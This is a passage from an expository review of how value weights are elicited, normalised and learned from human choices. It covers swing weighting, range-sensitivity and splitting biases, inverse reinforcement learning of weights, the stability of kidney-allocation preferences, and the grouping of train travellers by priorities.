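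Some comparisons between people also stay the same when the units change. A second driver with the original weights reversed, 1/3 on efficiency and 2/3 on sustainability, would spend up to 20 minutes to save a litre, four times as long as the first driver. The ratio is the same whether the weights refer to minutes or hours. With three or more values, though, comparing single weights can mislead even when both people's weights multiply the same scores, so it is safer to compare the ratio of two weights. All the weights share a fixed total, so changing the units for comfort can change which of two people has the larger weight on safety.

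### Normalising the scores

Many value scores have no everyday unit like minutes. Researchers may learn such a score from judgements about which of two options is safer or fairer. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that many scoring functions can fit the same judgements, and that a learned function may not get the size of the differences between options right. A reader who sees a weight of 0.6 on such a score can't tell how much safety or fairness one unit of the score represents.

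The usual repair is to normalise each score by its range, so that the worst option on each value gets 0 and the best gets 1:

normalised score = (score − worst score) / (best score − worst score).

This gives every value the same scale, though it doesn't correct errors in the spacing of the scores. Each weight then measures how much the person cares about going from the worst available level of a value to the best. The driver's two routes differ by three minutes and by fuel worth four minutes, so the weights become 3/7 for time and 4/7 for fuel. With only these two routes, the larger weight now correctly predicts the choice.

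The drawback is that the weights now depend on which options are available. Suppose the navigation program finds a third route, which takes 30 minutes and burns 1.2 litres. The driver would never take it, because the highway is faster and uses the same amount of fuel. But adding it widens the range of travel times from three minutes to 12, which changes the weights to 3/4 and 1/4.

| Scale for the scores | Weight on efficiency | Weight on sustainability |
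|---|---|---|
| Tens of minutes, litres | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Minutes, litres | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0 to 1 over the two routes | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0 to 1 over all three routes | 0.75 | 0.25 |

All four rows describe the same driver, who takes the highway every time.

A program that normalises the scores but keeps the weights fixed can make inconsistent choices. With weights of 0.6 on efficiency and 0.4 on sustainability, the city route beats the highway by 0.6 to 0.4 when they are the only two routes. Adding the slow route raises the highway's score to 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.85 and leaves the city route at 0.6. The program then switches from the city route to the highway, even though nobody would choose the slow route.

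Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives an example in which normalising prices over the available options produces a plainly bad result. A buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars on offer cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Normalising stretches this $200 gap over the whole scale, so the cheapest car wins easily, although the most expensive one is much better in every other respect. If the buyer had an $8,000 price range in mind when choosing the weights, the weight on price should have dropped to about 0.18.

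Monat lets people set the ends of each scale themselves. For price, they name one they would consider terrible and one they would consider excellent, so the scale stays the same when the list of cars changes. But when Monat tried this with 42 students and staff at an American university, their terrible prices for a family car ranged from $22,000 to $60,000 and their excellent ones from $10,000 to $22,000. Two of these people could therefore give price the same weight and still disagree widely about what a dollar is worth. An analyst can avoid this by fixing one range for everyone and publishing it.

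### A swing elicitation, step by step

Another approach keeps the range of the available options and makes sure people consider it when they give their weights. In swing weighting, people rate how much a move (a "swing") from the worst level to the best on each value would matter to them. Monat used this method with the same 42 people and three cars that cost between $22,900 and $23,100.

The interviewer first describes an imaginary car with the worst level of everything. It costs $23,100, does 22 miles per gallon, and scores 5 out of 10 for performance and 4 for style. The person may improve one feature to the best level among the three cars, and says which one they would choose, then which they would improve next, and so on. The first choice gets a rating of 100, and the person rates the other improvements relative to it. Dividing each rating by the total gives the weights. An imaginary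 buyer might answer like this:

| Value | Swing | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 4 to 7 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Performance | 5 to 8 | 80 | 0.32 |
| Fuel economy | 22 to 26 mpg | 50 | 0.20 |
| Price | $23,100 to $22,900 | 20 | 0.08 |

The weight of 0.08 means only that $200 is a small amount to this buyer compared with the other improvements, not that the buyer hardly cares about money. The buyer rates three points of style at 100 and $200 at 20, so if value rises evenly across each range, the buyer would pay about $333 for one more point of style. If prices differed by $10,000 instead, the same buyer would rate the price difference at 1,000, and its weight would be 1,000/1,230, or about 0.81.

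People don't find these questions easy. Two thirds of Monat's participants preferred rating importance directly, and some called it more intuitive and less confusing. With swing weights, six of the 42 ended up with the cheapest car ranked above the middle one, which cost $100 more, had better fuel economy and style, and performed equally well. Nobody did when Monat combined direct importance ratings with the scales that people had set themselves. The arithmetic nearly guaranteed this result, though Monat counts it in favour of the second method. On a typical participant's scale, $100 was worth less than a tenth of a point out of ten, so price would have needed more than 13 times the weight of style to put the cheaper car ahead.

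### Do people adjust their weights to the range?

Swing weighting works only if people's answers depend on the size of the swing. If the range of one value becomes T times as large and nothing else changes, the ratio of its weight to every other weight should also grow by a factor of T.

In *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) asked students to weight six attributes of apartments and six of sites for a natural gas plant. They then changed the range of one attribute in each problem, such as the number of break-ins per year, and asked for the weights again. The instructions told the students to take ranges into account. Twenty students each gave two usable answers. Only 19 of these 40 revised weights moved in the right direction, about what guessing would produce, and only one was correct.

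The researchers suspected that the task was too complicated, so they tried a much simpler one. They told 34 other students that gas mileage was twice as important as a car's weight in pounds, with weights of 0.667 and 0.333. They then said that somebody had found a way to double the mileage of every car. This doubles the range of mileage, so the ratio should go from 2:1 to 4:1 and the weights should become 0.8 and 0.2. Five students gave that answer, and 24 said that the weights should stay the same.

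Von Nitzsch and Weber's *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) found that people adjust their weights to the range of an attribute, but too little. The shortfall was smaller when weights were inferred by regression, a statistical method, than when people rated importance directly. Von Nitzsch and Weber also introduced an index of range sensitivity, which is 0 if people ignore the range and 1 if they adjust fully. According to Monat, their results on this index ran from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34.

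The wording of the question makes a big difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. Monat gives the index as 0.12 for direct importance ratings, 0.62 for swing weights, and 0.63 to 0.78 for weights derived from explicit exchanges. Fischer's explanation is that people pay more attention to ranges the more a question makes them compare amounts of one thing with amounts of another.

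Later work has not solved the problem. In *Gamified environmental multi-criteria decision analysis*, Aubert, Lienert and von Helversen (2022) asked 174 people to weight the goals of wastewater management. Some participants used a game-like interface that made the ranges prominent, but people adjusted their weights to the ranges too little with or without it. Some older studies are exceptions, such as a 1990 experiment by Goldstein in which students' weights did respond to the range of rents.

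One plausible explanation is that people who rate importance are answering a different question. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people treat importance as a fairly stable feature of a value, perhaps with some ordinary range in mind, and don't revise it for a particular list of options. This fits an experiment by Beattie and Baron, which Monat describes, where participants mostly ignored ranges but responded strongly to them when the scales were artificial and they couldn't relate them to anything they knew. Von Nitzsch and Weber's results count against the version in which people have an ordinary range in mind, since weights based on the range people found intuitive were no better than weights based on other ranges.

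Mistaken weights often lead to the right choice anyway. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' revised weights gave a different best option from the correct weights in only 3 of 40 cases. Errors are more likely to matter when the options barely differ on a heavily weighted value, as with the price of the cars. Monat calculates that the cheapest car would still win even with an adjustment of 0.62 on the index. But a system can choose well even if a reader of its weights misunderstands what the person would give up, so good decisions are weak evidence that the weights are readable.

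### Asking for exchanges directly

If people struggle to rate importance, an analyst can ask which exchanges they would accept and calculate the weights from the answers. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei tested this method with 336 people choosing an apartment (*Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, 2026). Rents ran from €600 to €1,500 a month, commutes from 5 to 15 kilometres, and distances to the shops from 100 to 500 metres.

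A typical question starts from an apartment with the worst level of everything. How much would the rent have to fall for that change to be as good as cutting the commute from 15 kilometres to 5? Suppose someone answers €1,050 and values every euro equally. Half of the rent range then matches the whole commute range, so the commute gets half the weight of rent. A similar question about the shops gives the remaining weight.

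There is more than one way to ask. The analyst can adjust the most important attribute to match each of the others, or adjust each of the others to match the least important one. Consistent answers would give the same weights either way, but Sun and colleagues found differences:

| Attribute, by the person's own ranking | Adjusting the most important attribute | Matching the least important attribute |
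|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 |

They attribute the gap to anchoring, in which people start from the worst level and don't move far enough away from it. This distorts the weights in opposite directions in the two versions. The average gaps are modest, but for one participant the weight on the middle attribute differed by 0.66. Sun and colleagues recommend combining both sets of answers, which gave a top weight of 0.581. This probably cancels some of the error, but nobody knows the participants' true weights, so the experiment can't show how close the combined weights are to them.

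### Splitting a value in two

Weights also depend on how finely an analyst divides the list of values. If safety has a weight of 0.5 and the analyst replaces it with passenger safety and pedestrian safety, the two new weights should add up to 0.5. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives that were broken down into three, four, five or six attributes in total. Objectives received significantly more weight when they were broken down in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting methods, though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from people's overall judgements of the options.

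Weber and colleagues suggest that spelling out the parts of a value makes people notice them more. Jacobi and Hobbs's *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007) offers another explanation, that people start by giving every item on the list an equal share and then adjust too little. For example, someone might care equally about safety and comfort but give weights halfway between equal shares and their real priorities. If safety is split into two kinds, the list has three items, so equal shares would be 0.33 each. Each kind of safety should get 0.25 but gets about 0.29, which raises the total for safety from 0.5 to 0.58. Jacobi and Hobbs built a model of this kind to estimate the bias and correct for it.

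Later experiments confirm that splitting changes weights, but not always in the same direction. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, reviewed five experiments, all of which reported a difference. In some experiments the effect appeared even though the researchers had told people to avoid it. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports that dividing an attribute can raise or lower its weight. The proposed reason is that the numbers people give mostly reflect the order of their priorities and only partly the strength of those priorities. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn against drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages, which tend towards equal weights whatever the individuals do.

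Most of these experiments used students and hypothetical decisions, so Marttunen and colleagues also examined 61 real environmental and energy cases. The structure of the list appeared to affect the weights there too, but they found no general tendency to weight every objective equally. In many real projects, people first weight the broad objectives and then divide each objective's weight among its parts. This can cause the opposite problem, because people avoid giving any broad objective a very high or very low weight, which leaves the parts of a finely divided objective to share too small a weight.

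Whoever writes a long list of criteria for an AI system may therefore influence the system's priorities without meaning to. If a list has ten criteria about honesty and two about kindness, and people weight them one at a time, honesty could end up with a large total mainly because the list describes it in more detail. A reader also needs to know how long the list is, because a weight of 0.05 is small among three values but more than four times the average among the 89 criteria that Gaebler and colleagues used.

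### What to publish beside a weight

For a weight to be readable, its publisher needs to supply the grounding, the units or ranges of the scores, and at least one exchange that the person would accept. For the driver, a complete entry could look like this:

- **Efficiency, 0.43.** Travel time from door to door, scored 0 at 21 minutes and 1 at 18 minutes.
- **Sustainability, 0.57.** Fuel burned on the trip, scored 0 at 2.0 litres and 1 at 1.2 litres.
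- **Exchange.** Starting from the city route, the driver would accept up to four extra minutes to save 0.8 litres.

The reader learns from the grounding that sustainability here covers fuel but not, for example, road wear. With the ranges, the reader can recalculate the weights when a new route appears. If a value score comes from a neural network and has no units, the publisher can describe two familiar options and give their scores, so readers can see how large a difference of 0.1 is.

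A driver can check the exchange more easily than the weight. Few people know whether their weight on sustainability is 0.57, but most drivers could say whether they would spend four more minutes on the road to save 0.8 litres of fuel. A driver who would refuse has found an error in the weights or in the scores. The entry should include the starting point, because someone may accept four extra minutes on an 18-minute trip but refuse them when already late. The answers in Sun and colleagues' experiment depended on which side of the exchange people adjusted, so it would also help to ask the question both ways and publish both answers if they differ.

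## How are weights learned from a person, and how well do they fit?

The weighting methods described so far rely on asking people directly about their priorities or trade-offs. AI developers often have to use other evidence, such as answers to a general questionnaire, the reasons people write down, or the choices they make. These sources can conflict for the same person, and deriving weights from any of them requires further assumptions.

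### Ratings and written reasons

Psychologists usually measure values with questionnaires. In Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, people read short descriptions of someone and rate how much that person is like them, from 1 to 6. Some people give high ratings to nearly everything, so Schwartz's scoring method centres the answers by subtracting each person's average rating from their rating of each value. Suppose Ana rates security 6, benevolence 5 and stimulation 4, while Ben rates them 4, 3 and 2. Ana's average is 5 and Ben's is 3, so both get centred scores of +1, 0 and −1, which reflect the same relative priorities.

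Centred scores can't be used as weights because some are negative. Dividing the raw ratings by their total gives positive weights but brings back the problem that centring solved. Ana's weights become 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, and Ben's become 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. Like other direct ratings of importance, the answers also don't specify ranges, so we can't infer any trade-offs from them.

Choices and the reasons people give for them at least come from a particular decision. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) uses a survey in which 1,376 people advised a Dutch municipality on its energy policy. Participants divided 100 points among six options and could explain each allocation in writing. Annotators marked the values mentioned in the explanations, and the researchers analysed the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape,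 leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

To infer values from the points alone, the researchers treated a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 explanations of that option mentioned it. Each value then received all the points that the participant gave to the options it was relevant to. For example, a participant might give 60 points to letting the municipality take the lead and 40 to generating energy on a large scale in a few places. All five values are relevant to the first option, and all but leadership and self-determination are relevant to the second, so those two get 60 points each and the other three get 100 each.

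Now suppose this person's only written reason is that somebody has to take charge. That reason reflects leadership, which is in joint last place by points. Siebert and colleagues resolve such conflicts in favour of the written reason. They follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate. In one of their methods, they assume that the three higher-ranked values played no part in the first choice and subtract that choice's 60 points from each. Those values fall to 40 points, and leadership moves up to joint first.

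Participants' choices and their written reasons produced very different rankings of values. Averaged over all participants, leadership ranked last when the researchers used only choices and first when they used only written reasons. Two evaluators then read each person's choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to that person. Where the evaluators agreed, a method that combined choices and reasons matched their judgement 3.3 times as often as a method that used only choices.

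This comparison is a weak test of how well choices alone reveal values. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six options, so the choice-only method ranked it first or joint first for every participant, whatever they chose. The evaluators had also read the explanations, which favours any method that uses those explanations. The two evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both judged, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right. All of these methods also only rank values, which doesn't show how much of one value a person would trade for another.

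### Learning what the values mean

In their paper on agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first learn the shared grounding and then learn each agent's numerical weights from behaviour. They don't learn the grounding from behaviour, because behaviour shows only what an agent likes best. For example, if someone always picks a when b and c are also available, their choices don't show whether b is better than c.

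Instead, the method uses comparisons made for one value at a time. For each pair of trips, the data record which one does better on, say, sustainability, and by how much. The researchers express the answer with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

y = e^A(τ) / (e^A(τ) + e^A(τ′)),

where A(τ) and A(τ′) are the two trips' scores on that value. Most researchers read y as the probability that someone prefers the first trip. Here it measures the strength of the preference, with 0.5 meaning that the trips are equally good. In the example of the two routes, the city route scores 0.3 higher than the highway on efficiency, so y is 0.57. It scores 0.8 lower on sustainability, so y is 0.31.

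A neural network starts with arbitrary scores for the trips. The training program calculates the y that these scores imply for each pair and adjusts the network to bring it closer to the recorded y. Once the two match, the gaps between scores must also be right, because ln(y/(1 − y)) equals A(τ) − A(τ′). Judgements of only which trip does better would not determine the size of these gaps.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a chain of comparisons connects all the trips, training to a perfect fit recovers the true scores up to a constant. The constant is harmless because it raises every trip's total equally. People can't report y to two decimal places, so the researchers suggest asking them to rate each trip on a fixed scale and using the ratings in place of the true scores. Any unevenness in the ratings would then carry over to the learned scores.

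People would also find it hard to make enough comparisons. Two simulations tested the method, one with 10,000 comparisons per value and the other with 7,000, all calculated from the true scores without error. Far fewer can be enough in the best case. If a value score is a weighted sum of three known road features, comparisons among four well-chosen trips determine it completely.

### Learning the weights from behaviour

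The second step uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, so it fits anything the agent does. The maximum-entropy version of the method narrows down the options by assuming that agents usually, but not always, choose what is best for them. The probability of a trip is roughly proportional to e to the power of its total reward. This is the most random of all the ways of behaving that earn the same average scores, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the data.

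The program finds the weights by trial and correction:

1. It starts with a guess at the weights and combines the value scores into a single reward.
2. It computes the policy that an agent with this reward would follow.
3. It compares how often this policy and the real agent take each action in each state.
4. It raises the weight of any value on which the real agent scores higher than the policy, lowers the weight where the agent scores lower, and returns to the second step.

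In the two-route example, drivers with efficiency weights of 0.1 and 0.7 both prefer the highway. Under the maximum-entropy assumption, the first takes it on 67% of trips and the second on 51%, so an observer who watches enough trips can tell them apart by how often they take it. If a driver takes the highway on 60% of trips, the efficiency weight w must satisfy 0.8 − 1.1w = ln(0.6/0.4), so w is about 0.36.

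However, this number depends on how random the observer assumes the driver to be. If the observer assumes the driver is twice as sensitive to differences in the totals, the same 60% implies a weight of about 0.54, which makes efficiency the more important value instead of the less important one. Siebert and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Mindermann and Armstrong argue that behaviour alone can't reveal both what people want and how rationally they pursue it. Watching the driver choose between many different pairs of routes would help with this simple kind of randomness, but not with systematic mistakes.

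### Two simulated tests

The first simulation again uses the firefighters who weigh professionalism against proximity, in a burning building with 1,200 possible states. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues created agents with six different sets of weights and tried to recover them. With the true grounding, the learned weights were correct to three decimal places. With the learned grounding, they were off by at most 0.002. For example, weights of (0.4, 0.6) were recovered as (0.401, 0.601). The learned weights and scores also ranked more than 99% of randomly chosen pairs of action sequences correctly.

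These conditions were close to ideal. The program had the agents' exact policies, so it could calculate how often they took each action instead of estimating this from a sample of their behaviour. The firefighters also acted randomly in exactly the way the learning method assumes, so there was no need to guess how consistent they were.

The second simulation uses part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments and three values. Sustainability and efficiency again depend on fuel and travel time, and comfort depends on a cost that is higher on faster roads. The learned policies chose the same routes as the agents, apart from ties, but some of the weights were clearly wrong. The table lists the weights on sustainability, comfort and efficiency, in that order, for five of the ten agents.

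| True weights | Learned weights | Random pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 95.0% |
| (0, 0.67, 0.33) | (0.127, 0.695, 0.178) | 98.3% |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | 97.8% |
| (0.33, 0, 0.67) | (0.409, 0.017, 0.574) | 98.1% |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0.009, 0.982, 0.009) | 99.8% |

The agent in the first row places no weight on fuel, yet its learned weight for sustainability is 0.148. It also weights efficiency twice as heavily as comfort, while the learned weights for the two are nearly equal. A reader would misjudge this agent's priorities from the learned weights, even though they predict all of its routes and 95% of its other preferences.

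### Why correlated values hide the weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues trace the errors to a correlation between two of the values. Cars in the simulation use less fuel on faster roads, so a route that saves time tends to save fuel too. It is easiest to see why this matters in an extreme case. If every road had the same score R for sustainability and efficiency, and the score C for comfort, the reward would be

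w₁R + w₂C + w₃R = (w₁ + w₃)R + w₂C.

Only the sum of the first and third weights would affect the ranking. The weights (0, 0.33, 0.67) and (0.67, 0.33, 0) would rank every route identically, although one describes a driver in a hurry and the other an environmentalist.

The correlation is imperfect in the actual network, so different weights rank some routes differently. But the simulated drivers always take their best route, and a small change in the weights usually doesn't change which route is best. This probably adds to the errors. By contrast, even a small change in the firefighters' weights slightly changes their probabilities.

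Watching the same drivers for longer wouldn't help, because the program already had the exact routes they would take. A choice that trades fuel against time would help. For example, the first agent in the table would refuse a route that saves one unit of fuel, takes 0.2 more units of time and is equally comfortable, since it doesn't care about fuel. The learned weights predict that it would accept, because 0.148 − 0.2 × 0.447 is positive. A second question could offer one more unit of comfort for 0.7 more units of time, with equal fuel. The agent would refuse again, because its true weights give 0.33 − 0.7 × 0.67, which is negative, but the learned weights predict that it would accept, because 0.405 − 0.7 × 0.447 is positive.

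The roads may not offer such choices, but a questionnaire can include hypothetical ones. An observer could also follow the same drivers in a city where the fast roads burn more fuel. Until someone does one of these things, publishing the range of weights that fit the behaviour would be more accurate than publishing a single list. Which weights are correct matters as soon as conditions change. If the first agent moved to that city, a navigation program with the learned weights could send it on slower routes to save fuel it doesn't care about.

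The agents in both simulations had weighted-sum preferences by construction. The tests therefore show that the method can find weights that exist, or at least weights that lead to the same behaviour, but not that people's preferences have this form. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

### Do people repeat their own answers?

Some of the best evidence about people comes from hypothetical decisions about kidney transplants. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) showed participants pairs of patients and asked which one should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study, where patients differed in up to four features, and 52 people in a second. The second study used five features: years of life gained,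 elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, and obesity. The researchers picked most of the features at random, which prevents the kind of correlation that caused problems on the Shanghai roads.

Each session repeated the same six pairs of patients, with the patients and features in a different order. When one patient was the obvious choice, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs in the second study, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. In one of these pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one dependent and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer.

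Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers, since they took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a weighted model to each person's choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula in its usual sense, as a probability. People changed their minds more often about patients whose weighted totals were close. A weighted model with some randomness predicts this pattern, so the finding supports the model. The pattern also makes the weights harder to learn, because answers are least reliable on close choices, which are the most informative about a person's trade-offs.

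The researchers then fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models would choose the same patient, over all possible pairs. For comparison, they did the same with simulated people who always applied a fixed order of priorities.

| Weighted models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 79.9% | 77.7% |
| One person in two sessions | 84.8% | 82.7% |
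| A perfectly consistent simulated person in two sessions | 90.3% | 89.3% |

Even the consistent simulated people don't reach 100%, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model exactly. Real people score about 6 points lower, which suggests that their way of deciding shifts between sessions. Boerstler and colleagues find it surprising that people agree with themselves only about 5 points more than with others. But the comparison between people used models based on all of each person's sessions. Those models contain less random error, so different people look more alike than they would if each model used a single session.

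*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found similar instability in a larger group of 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions choosing between pairs of patients described by eight features. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models of the same person from different sessions also agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though this trend was weak. A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and models were least stable than for the 147 whose answers and models were most stable.

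People with the most stable preferences came to rely more on the features they considered most important, while those with the least stable preferences kept changing how much each feature mattered. Keswani and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the first pattern. People may have worked out what they really think, in which case a developer should use the later weights. Or they may have got tired and stopped reading everything, in which case the earlier weights are better. Choices alone can't show which happened, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

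### How well do weighted models predict kidney choices?

Despite this instability, weighted models predict people's choices well. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the answers of 55 people from Boerstler and colleagues' two studies. They trained models on 70% of each person's choices and tested them on the rest. Logistic regression, which puts one weight on each feature, predicted 90% of the choices in the first study and 89% in the second. Their own model, which can give each feature a curve or a threshold and let one feature change the effect of another, predicted 90% in both.

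People in the second study gave their usual answer 93% of the time, averaged over the easy and the controversial repeated pairs. If the other pairs were about as hard, even a perfect model of how someone usually decides would be right only about 93% of the time. A simple model that reaches 89% is close to this limit, so it is hard to tell from accuracy whether another model describes the person better.

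For one participant in the first study, the weighted model missed two rules that the more flexible model found. According to the flexible model, this person cared a lot about whether a patient had any dependents but very little about whether there were one or two, and extra years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The weighted model did find that dependents and alcohol were the most important features, and its accuracy was only slightly lower, at 76% against 78%.

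A better grounding can capture the first rule by scoring dependents as 0 for none and 1 for any. The second rule links two features, so rescaling can't capture it.

Nobody knows for certain how that participant decided, so Cousins and colleagues also simulated people whose rules they did know. One simulated person gave a point to the patient who would gain more years, one to each patient with dependents, and one to each patient who had waited more than six years, with some random noise added to the totals. Logistic regression predicted 74% of this person's choices and the more flexible model 76%, but only the flexible model revealed the thresholds. A weighted model can therefore predict nearly as well as possible and still misrepresent how someone decides.

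### What people say about how they decide

Interviews suggest that such rules are common. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the American public to choose between kidney patients and explain their reasoning. Half applied thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before using it. One cared only whether a patient had any dependents, explaining that losing a parent is an enormous loss whether one child suffers it or two. Others counted dependents only if they were young. One participant compared years of life gained first and considered dependents only when the years were close.

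Some people used something much closer to a weighted sum. One gave each patient a point for every feature in their favour, then gave more weight to dependents and years of life. But four of the 20 people changed their minds during the interview about whether some feature mattered, and six were unsure of their judgements.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models are difficult to justify for moral decisions. The thresholds and conditional rules support this conclusion, but some of their evidence is compatible with a weighted sum. One participant reported putting more weight on waiting time in the third comparison than in the second because the patients were otherwise more similar. Even with fixed weights, waiting time becomes more decisive as the other differences shrink. People who say they gave a factor more weight may mean only that it made more difference in that decision.

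The interviews also have limits. People's explanations may not match how they reached their decisions, and Boerstler and colleagues had already found two of the three comparisons difficult. Some participants confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend to a hospital.

At the end, the researchers described five ways of deciding and asked participants how well each matched their own. Many chose the method of giving each feature a weight and adding up the results, and some said they had been trying to do this. But when the interviewers asked for the weights, these participants could say which features counted more, but not how much more.

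## How many sets of weights does a diverse population need?

The users of a navigation app have different priorities. Its developer could use one set of weights for everybody, one for each person, or one for each group of similar people. A single set is easy to publish and discuss but may describe nobody. If half the drivers care only about time and half only about fuel, equal weights are wrong for all of them. Personal weights can fit everyone, but each set rests on one person's answers. In Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study, 60 answers were too few to determine even a perfectly consistent person's weights exactly. Grouping similar people pools their answers and keeps the number of sets small enough to read.

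In their 2025 paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues present a method that finds groups within a population and learns a separate set of weights for each. It learns one grounding for the whole population, so every group's weights multiply the same value scores.

### Measuring how well the groups describe people

The researchers judge the result by counting agreements in three ways:

- Coherence is the share of people's judgements about single values that the shared scores reproduce. If someone considers train A more comfortable than train B, A should have the higher comfort score.
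- Representativeness is the share of a person's choices that their group's weights reproduce, averaged over everyone.
- Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which two groups' weights predict different choices, measured for the two most similar groups. If it is 0, at least two groups are interchangeable.

Adding groups tends to raise representativeness and lower conciseness. To balance the two, the method looks for a high value of

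conciseness / (1 − representativeness),

which adapts a standard clustering measure called the Dunn index. The denominator is the share of choices that the weights get wrong. Coherence takes priority over this ratio, so the method considers only groupings whose value scores are as coherent as possible.

Learning the value scores first and the weights afterwards can fail, because coherence measures only whether the scores put options in the right order, and the gaps between scores matter too. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give an example with two values and three options. A person ranks the options a, c, b on the first value and b, c, a on the second, and prefers a to b and b to c overall. Suppose the scores are (1, 0) for a, (0, 1) for b and (0.3, 0.3) for c. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 then give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which fit. If c scores (0.3, 0.7) instead, the order on each value is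 unchanged, but no weights fit, because preferring a to b requires the first weight to be larger and preferring b to c requires the second to be larger.

The method therefore learns the scores and weights together. The drawback is that people's overall choices now influence the value scores, which are supposed to record only what each value means.

### How the algorithm forms groups

The program needs each person's overall choices and some comparisons for each value separately. One neural network per value computes the scores, and each group has its own list of weights.

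1. The program creates several candidate solutions with random scores and weights. The researcher sets the maximum number of groups.
2. It picks one of the better candidates and sometimes changes it at random, by dissolving a group, adding one or slightly altering the scores and weights.
3. It assigns each person to the group whose weights fit their choices best.
4. It adjusts the weights and scores to fit each group's choices better and to make the groups' predictions more different. If the scores for any value become less coherent than the best so far, the program increases the penalty for errors on that value.
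5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 a few times, stores the result if it is good enough, and returns to step 2.

Steps 3 and 4 are a form of expectation-maximisation, a common clustering method. The method can get stuck on a grouping that no small adjustment improves, even if a much better one exists. The random changes in step 2 help the program escape such groupings.

### 388 train travellers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the time between trains). The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They also compared the routes on each value themselves, counting a faster route as more time-efficient, a cheaper one as more cost-efficient, and one with both fewer changes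 and a shorter headway as more comfortable.

The weights reproduced 80.7% of choices with one group, 81.5% with two and 84.5% with three. With one group, comfort had a weight of 0.99. The table describes the three groups, with values averaged over ten runs of the program.

| Group | People | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
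| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The groups are clearly distinct. Conciseness was 0.429, so even the two most similar groups would choose differently in about 43% of comparisons.

The improvement in fit is less impressive. Using three groups instead of one explains about one more choice for every three people, each of whom made nine. The fit would improve somewhat even if all travellers had the same priorities and chose with some randomness, because the program gives each person whichever of the three sets of weights fits their answers best. Predicting choices that the program had not seen would separate real differences from luck, but the researchers describe no such test.

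The study also doesn't establish that there are three kinds of traveller. The program always used as many groups as it was allowed, from two to twelve. The ratio it was meant to maximise was highest with two groups, but the researchers preferred three because the gain in representativeness was more noticeable.

Trip purpose gives some independent support, because the program did not use it. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but only 9% of the sample. Shoppers made up 16% of the cost group but only 8% of the sample, and the cost group also had lower incomes and less access to cars. The business result is stronger because it involves about 20 people where one would expect eight, while the shopping result involves about six where one would expect three. But purpose does not reliably predict any one person's group, since by these percentages over 40% of business travellers and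 about three quarters of shoppers were in the comfort group.

### What the comfort score measures

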